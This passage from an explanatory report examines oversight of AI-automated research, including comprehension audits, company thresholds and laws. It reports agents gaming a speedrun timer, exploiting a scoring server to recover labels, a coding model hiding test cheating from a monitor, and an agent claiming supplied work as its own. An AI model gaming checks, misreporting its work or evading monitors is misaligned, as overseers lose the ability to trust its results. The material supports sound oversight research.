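People also choose designs by their benchmark results, and often adopt a method before anyone can explain it, as they did with Muon. Automated search differs partly in scale. Suppose score and monitorability follow bell curves across the candidates, with a correlation of −0.3. The best-scoring of 10 candidates will on average be 0.46 standard deviations below the mean in monitorability, and the best of 10,000 will be 1.16 below. Testing more candidates therefore further lowers the expected level of any property that conflicts with the score.

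People also apply standards that they never put into a score. Google's engineers, for example, chose AlphaEvolve's scheduling function over a trained network partly because they could read it. Someone who reviews the winning design can still apply such standards, but only to properties they can see.

Another reply is to put safety into the score. Anwar and colleagues did this with a reward that measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output. The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt. The reward compares the probability of an output given its own reasoning with the average probability given all of them. Leaving out an adjustment for length, it is

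log(p_own / p_average)

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, the reward is 0.98. If the reasoning makes no difference, the probabilities are equal and the reward is zero.

Starting from the model with shortened reasoning, this training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability. In a harder test, Anwar and colleagues used a coding model that had learned to cheat on its tests and hide this from a monitor. Before the new training, the model cheated in 86% of attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterward, it cheated in 27% of attempts, and the monitor caught 37% of the cheating.

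Developers can only reward properties they have thought of and can measure, and rewarding a measurement can make it unreliable. Anwar and colleagues kept the monitor's verdicts out of the reward because training against a monitor can teach a model to hide misbehaviour instead of stopping it. They say more work is needed to find out whether the gains survive further training and deliberate evasion.

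### Gaming the clock in the CIFAR speedrun

In the July 2026 CIFAR speedrun study mentioned earlier, the image classifier had to reach 94% accuracy on one graphics processor. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts of up to 100 million tokens. All three models tried to improve their times by changing what the timer measured, and Fable did so most persistently and inventively.

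According to the timer the agents used, Fable's attempts ended up 22% faster than the solution it started from. After the researchers removed the gaming, its best attempt was 7.6% faster. The table shows how some of the tricks affected that attempt.

| Version of Fable's best solution | Training time |
|---|---|
| Starting solution | 1.978 seconds |
| Real improvements only | 1.828 seconds |
| Data preparation moved to before the clock starts | 1.766 seconds |
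| Faster machines selected as well | 1.726 seconds |

Fable also added a 60-second pause before the timed part to let the processor cool, which saved about 9 milliseconds. Its notes used the word "genuine" only for changes to the algorithm and low-level code. Fable apparently knew that cooling the processor didn't make training more efficient, but the researchers don't think it regarded the pause as cheating.

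In the best attempt, Fable used the cooling trick only late in the run. It had declared its work complete with half its tokens unused, and an automatic message then prompted it to keep improving. An outer loop that rewards any lower number can continue after the model has run out of good ideas.

The researchers found the problems by auditing the code afterwards. They then counted preparation time, averaged over many machines and ran the corrected solution 200 times. Fable's own summaries would not have been enough to reveal the problems. In another attempt, it described parts of the solution it had been given as its own work, an overstatement similar to those in the InnovationEval write-ups.

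The real gain came mainly from training first on 24 × 24 pixel images, then on 28 × 28, and finally on the full 32 × 32. People already used this technique in contests with larger images, so Fable had transferred a known idea to a new task.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

An Anthropic project gave agents a problem closer to the design of learning algorithms. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked them to find better ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem resembles one that people may face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered:

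(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's performance when it trains on correct labels. If the weak teacher were 60% accurate and the ceiling were 80%, a student with 70% accuracy would have recovered half the gap.

The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Their main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model use. The agents could design new methods and submit unlimited solutions, so the scores don't directly compare their inventiveness with the researchers'.

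One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example and combines its label with the student's own opinion. Suppose the student gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is wrong 40% of the time on such examples, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

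If the teacher is wrong only 10% of the time, the probability drops to 0.21. The student trains on these probabilities, and the method then repeats the estimate with the improved student.

The agents also found several ways to exploit the scoring:

- In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct.
- In coding, they grouped solutions by the language model that had written them, because some models were right more often. They also ran the solutions against tests of their own, which made the teacher's labels unnecessary.
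- They trained with many random seeds, kept the best-scoring model and used it to train the next one.
- They changed one prediction at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct label. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

None of the researchers had predicted these exploits. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around 10 over hundreds of hours of work.

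The researchers had also prepared test sets of harder problems or different data, but the shortcuts worked on those too in mathematics and coding. The researchers therefore ran the main search on chat preferences, which were harder to exploit, and kept mathematics and coding for testing the finished methods. The agents could still see their test scores throughout the search, so the 0.97 is not a clean test result.

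The best method transferred to both mathematics and coding after some tuning, while a second transferred to mathematics but failed on coding. The researchers also tried training Claude Sonnet 4 with the method that combines the two opinions, using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they measured the larger model's own opinion poorly, so a better version might still work.

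So far, people can understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took the researchers much less time than coming up with them would have. But the researchers expect that agents rewarded only for outcomes will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. They suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

### Checks that the search can't learn from

In both projects, the score kept improving while the agents exploited it. The researchers found the exploits using information outside the score, such as an audit of the code or results on an unrelated dataset. Lion's developers had similarly used much larger training tasks to reject overfitted optimisers. AIDE², the search that rewrites a research agent, needs the same kind of independent check.

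Agents have also altered evaluation settings in real research infrastructure, so the evaluator needs protection from the agents it scores. Preventing edits isn't enough, because when Wen and colleagues kept the labels on a remote server, the agents still recovered some of them from the scores the server returned. A final test that developers use only once, after the search has ended, avoids this leak because the agents can't use its result to revise their work.

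Checks on a finished model can also miss mistakes in how it was trained. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that Anthropic mistakenly let the training signal depend on Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes. OpenAI found the same kind of mistake in the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, after building an automated system to look for such errors. OpenAI concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed, saying the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. People made these mistakes, but an automated search that edits reward code could make them too, and would keep them if the score improved.

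An outside check can gradually become part of the selection process. Korbak and colleagues give the example of developers who read chains of thought to find and fix flaws in training. Over many training runs, this could favour models whose reasoning doesn't reveal the flaws they exploit.

METR raises a similar concern about GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. METR says a test shortly before release could not determine whether they had, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

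## Proposals and rules for overseeing automated AI development

The learning algorithm has already shaped a model by the time a developer tests the finished version. Oversight of automated design therefore has to start earlier, when an agent proposes a change to the training recipe or a researcher approves one. Several proposals from 2026 would start oversight at this stage. Most existing rules, and the safety thresholds that AI companies set for themselves, instead depend on what models can do or how fast they are improving.

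### How automation changes the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues explain that automation can change both how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets. In the earlier example, engineers spent 10 hours a week reviewing 40 changes that needed an hour each, which left a gap of 30 hours. Suppose agents take over some routine coding, and the engineers spend the 20 hours a week this frees on review. If the agents also double the number of changes to 80, the engineers do 30 hours of review where 80 are needed, and the gap grows to 50 hours. If a reliable AI reviewer then cuts the time per change to 15 minutes, the 80 changes need only 20 hours of review and the gap disappears.

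However, the engineers might not spend the extra time on review. Chan and colleagues point out that the engineers could instead use it to make models more capable, which would create more work that needs oversight. An AI reviewer might also miss errors that a person would catch.

Counting hours also treats every change as equally important. If AI progress speeds up, a single decision to train the next model could bring a larger jump in ability than it does today, and would deserve more attention. More capable agents might make fewer errors than people, which would reduce the need for oversight. But if companies need far fewer researchers, a handful of people could end up making the decisions about dangerous capabilities, with few colleagues who could object.

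### Metrics that bear on design decisions

Five of Chan and colleagues' fourteen metrics are especially relevant to choosing a learning algorithm. The table applies them to a new optimiser that an agent has proposed.

| Metric | What it would record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI permission list | Whether agents may change the training recipe without a person's approval | Approvals that people give without looking |
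| Survey on high-stakes decisions | Whether AI proposed the optimiser, analysed the tests or recommended it | Whether the decision was a good one |
| Oversight retrospective | Who reviewed the change, and when anyone found a defect | Defects that nobody has found yet |
| Oversight red-teaming | How often reviewers catch an agent that has instructions to sabotage the work | Whether agents would do this without instructions |
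| Researchers' use of time | Hours spent checking AI's work | How carefully they checked it |

Companies would have to collect most of these data themselves. Permission lists are among the easiest to collect, because any company that uses agents already has to decide what the agents may do. Retrospectives are harder, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect. For example, an optimiser that helps a small model but not a large one may contain no error.

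Outside organisations could write the surveys and the time-tracking software. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments collect some results confidentially, including those on high-stakes decisions, which could reveal a company's strategy. A company that fears regulation has a reason to understate how much it has automated, so independent checks would be important.

Many of the metrics only show automation that has already happened. Bodkin and colleagues add that none of the metrics comes with a level at which a company should stop. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, more AI involvement in major decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI's work were also rising. But someone would still have to decide how much of an increase is too much.

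### How a comprehension audit works

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, recommended that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as AI takes over the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to check this. In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a piece of research have to explain it to an independent examiner, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis:

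1. Auditors with access to the company's code, experiments and plans choose a contribution, such as a change to the training recipe. They may choose it because it is important, because the data suggest that nobody reviewed it closely, or at random.
2. They study the code and records without telling the team.
3. At short notice, they question the team for up to about 90 minutes. Team members can use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They have to show what they understood when they approved the work.
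4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
5. After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company holds back every release that depends on it, including releases for internal use. The restrictions end when the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem.

After repeated failures, the company suspends the unit's right to release anything, withdraws affected releases and adds safeguards. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

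A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes that agents wrote. The people who directed the work and accepted the results are still responsible for all of it. Nobody has to know everything, but for each important aspect at least one team member must have the required understanding:

| Required understanding | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design, behaviour of the code, how and why the team did the work |
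| Good familiarity | Main findings, analysis of the results |
| Limited | The model's internals, root causes of its behaviour |

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with an invented team whose software ranks training runs and automatically forwards the best model. The team leader says the software ignores runs that end early. When the auditor asks to see the code, it shows that the software fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails, even though people had reviewed every code change. In a second example, an engineer makes a mistake in analysing a strange result but passes because he can explain what he did and why. The audit tests whether people understand their work, so a team can pass with mediocre research.

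### A discovered optimiser under audit

Suppose a company has just found Lion through a search, and a team wants to use it instead of AdamW to train the next language model. The grading rules list the optimisation approach under architecture and design, so the team would need a deep understanding of it. The auditors might ask:

- What happens to Lion's steps when gradients become very small?
- Why does the final version average over about 100 steps when the search's own program averaged over about 560?
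- How did the team rule out optimisers that work only on small tasks?
- What happened to Lion's advantage as the language models grew?

A team that had studied the six-line program and the search records could answer all of these questions. The team could not explain why Lion beats AdamW on images, but it would still pass because the exemption for root causes means contributors don't have to understand deep learning better than the rest of the industry does. A stricter standard would also have ruled out many human designs, including SwiGLU.

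The exemption would help less with DiscoPOP, the loss function that GPT-4 proposed. A team that knew only its benchmark scores could not say why the loss rises when a model first moves towards the preferred answer, or why training can fail when β is small. Anyone can work out the first from the formula, without knowing anything about the trained model's internals. The grading rules also call for contributors to explain failure modes, so this team should fail under them.

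A learned optimiser such as Celo2 is harder to grade because a small trained network produces its updates. Contributors need a deep understanding of the optimisation approach but only a limited understanding of a model's internals, and Celo2 is both part of the optimisation approach and a model. Bodkin and colleagues don't say which standard would apply. If the weaker standard applies, a company could avoid difficult questions about a formula by replacing it with a network. If the stricter one applies, few learned optimisers could pass, since researchers have only partly explained even the simplest ones.

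One solution would be to limit the exemption to the model in training. The team would have to show how the output of any network that helps train that model responds to its inputs, as *Discovered Policy Optimisation* did with its map.

Recipes with dozens of small machine-made changes may be a more common problem than learned optimisers. Auditors would ask the team to explain each change. If the team answered that the score improved, the auditors would know why the search kept the change but not what the change does. They would have to decide how many such answers to accept.

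### Costs and objections

Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial of 22 audits at one company. Two full-time auditors would need about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. That is about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, which is little for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

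The number of audits depends on how common failures are. If a share p of contributions would fail, n random audits find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 99% chance takes 17 audits if p = 25% and 90 if p = 5%. At the same rate, 90 audits would take about 4,000 auditor hours.

Random selection can show that a company is generally losing its understanding, but it could easily miss a single dangerous change. If a company makes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and auditors pick 17 at random, each has a 1.7% chance of being picked. Auditors should therefore always include any new learning algorithm meant for a large training run among the contributions they examine.

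Bodkin and colleagues discuss several objections. Auditors may go easy on a company that pays them or controls their access, and there are only a few leading developers to work for. Teams may cram before the meeting, so they get little notice. Companies could blame individual engineers for systems that nobody can fully control, so the proposal forbids punishing people for a failed audit. Competition could also push companies to weaken the standard unless the law requires it.

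A deeper disagreement is whether people need to understand the work at all. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, has described a stage of AI adoption in which Claude starts most agents and people step in only when something goes wrong, and he wrote that Anthropic was moving towards it. If AI reviewers catch more errors than people do, stopping work until an engineer can explain it may cause delays and add little safety. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own, so people should keep responsibility until someone does.

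Nobody has tried a comprehension audit yet. Nuclear plant operators and pilots take comparable examinations, but reactors and aircraft are much better understood than deep learning. A trial might also be hard to interpret, because if every team passed, that could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audit doesn't detect ignorance.

### Developers' thresholds for automated research

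The largest American developers have set their own thresholds for automated research. Anthropic's threshold is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and which the company still listed as current in December. The entries below for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from their frameworks of April 2025 and September 2025, respectively.

| Company | Threshold | Main consequence |
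|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI | Work towards the goals of a public safety roadmap |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated | Stop further development until adequate safeguards are defined |
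| Google DeepMind | AI greatly speeds up AI progress, or could do all the work of one of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | Stronger security |

According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), for Anthropic's threshold to be met, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the consequence shown in the table, but for an earlier version of the policy. That consequence commits Anthropic to pursue safety goals but not to stop development.

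It is hard to tell when a company has crossed such a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found the company noticeably less confident, partly because its best task-based tests were no longer informative.

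METR reviewed that August rating as part of its assessment of research speed at Anthropic. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Both findings can be true because the threshold is meant to give a warning before the risk is high. The disagreement about the threshold is narrow, because Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2 and METR's estimate was too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above 2.

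Anthropic soon changed its position. In early November, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it announced that it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the earlier one was about a single model and the announcement was about the company's research as a whole. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in METR's assessment, had already concluded from its findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

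According to FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its research thresholds as not reached. In October, FutureSearch estimated a chance of about 31% that a crossing would be reported by the end of 2027.

Companies can pause development when a model crosses a threshold. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after the model crossed a "critical" threshold, though that threshold was for cybersecurity rather than automated AI development.

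Outside reviewers also work on terms that the companies set. Besides having the right to redact METR's findings, Anthropic could have blocked METR's October review of a different part of the risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

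None of these thresholds depends on who or what designs the learning algorithm. A company could double its rate of progress with human-designed algorithms, or it could adopt a loss function that an agent invented and see no measurable change.

### Proposals to slow the pace of research

Bodkin and colleagues summarise two proposals that would limit AI research directly. In *How to Pace the US Frontier* (August 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project propose a cap on the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, and a mandatory delay before they use a new model for AI research. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes capability checkpoints, which would make the pace of development depend on how capable models have become.

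A compute cap would limit large tests much more than searches that use tiny runs. If a cap allowed research equal to one full training run a year, a company could still do ten searches like the one in the earlier example, which tested 10,000 designs in tiny runs. The same compute would allow only ten tests at a tenth of full size. Companies could therefore have many new designs but less evidence about how they behave in large models, unless the cap exempted safety tests. An exemption would be hard to enforce, because a large test of a new optimiser shows both whether it is safe and whether it is better.

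A delay would give people time to look for hidden problems in a model before it starts editing the code that trains its successor. If a company finishes a new model every six months and has to wait three months before using it for research, its researchers would have to rely on the previous model half of the time. That would slow any feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. But a delay wouldn't prevent older models from changing the learning algorithm, and GPT-4 could already propose usable loss functions in 2024.

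Researchers disagree about whether anyone can draw a clear red line. Bodkin and colleagues cite Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), who interviewed 25 AI researchers. Fourteen ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Some interviewees doubted that red lines would work. One argued that making a red line more concrete makes it less relevant to the abstract danger of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an ever-faster rate.

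The same problem applies to learning algorithms. A rule that no agent may edit the optimiser without approval is easy to check, but an agent could have a similar effect by changing the learning-rate schedule or the data. A ban on uncontrolled self-improvement would cover everything people worry about, but nobody could say exactly when a company had broken it.

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but much less understanding of how far this would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be. It still recommends some preparation, partly because a political backlash could otherwise lead to badly designed rules, such as broad bans on new data centres.

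Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*). On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing releases doesn't in itself stop a company from using new models in its own research.

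### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, deals most directly with developers' internal use of AI. Since January 2026, it has applied to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework. Chan and colleagues note that the framework must describe how the company handles catastrophic risk from its internal use of AI, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

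The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of this risk, normally every three months. It must report certain serious incidents within 15 days, including cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A company doesn't have to report a new loss function unless, in its own assessment, it connects the change to a risk of that size. The law also lets the company decide what its framework requires. New York's RAISE Act, another state law on frontier AI, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

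The European Union's AI Act largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. However, companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the market must assess serious risks from the models' development as well as their use. They must also keep technical documentation of the training methods, what the model is designed to optimise for, and the reasons for key design choices. The EU's AI Office can ask to see this documentation.

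This documentation would have to include a loss function or optimiser found by automated search if it was a key design choice. The search score might be the only reason the company can give for that choice, and the Act doesn't specify whether that is enough.

The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories agree to send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report describes how the company trained the model, how this differs from its earlier models, and how it uses the model to develop others. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when assessing risks.

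Article 14 of the Act requires that people who oversee the use of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, can understand its abilities and limits. It doesn't require a developer's engineers to understand the learning algorithm.

### Which measures reach the learning algorithm

The table compares the main measures by when they would act and whether they would affect a new update rule or loss function.

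| Measure | When it acts | Does it reach a new learning algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| AI permission list | Before the change | Yes, if the list covers the training recipe |
| Comprehension audit | After the change but before further releases | Yes, if the auditors choose it |
| Compute cap | During research | Indirectly, by limiting tests |
| Delay before research use | Before a new model starts doing research | Indirectly, by limiting which models can propose changes |
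| SB 53 | While the company uses AI internally | Only if the company sees a catastrophic risk |
| EU documentation and reports | Around the time of release | Yes, but only as a description |
| Developers' thresholds and capability checkpoints | When models or progress reach a set level | No |
| Pause in releases | After training | No |

Permission lists and comprehension audits are the only measures here that could stop a company from using a learning algorithm its staff don't understand. No law in the table requires either. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published rules under which a leading developer must show that its staff understand their work before it can continue.

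Companies could combine human approval with audits with little extra work. Before each large training run, a named researcher would have to approve every change to the loss function, update rule and schedule, and auditors would always examine those changes. Frontier training runs are rare enough that this would take only a few audits a year. The researcher would still have to judge from smaller experiments how a new rule will behave at full scale.
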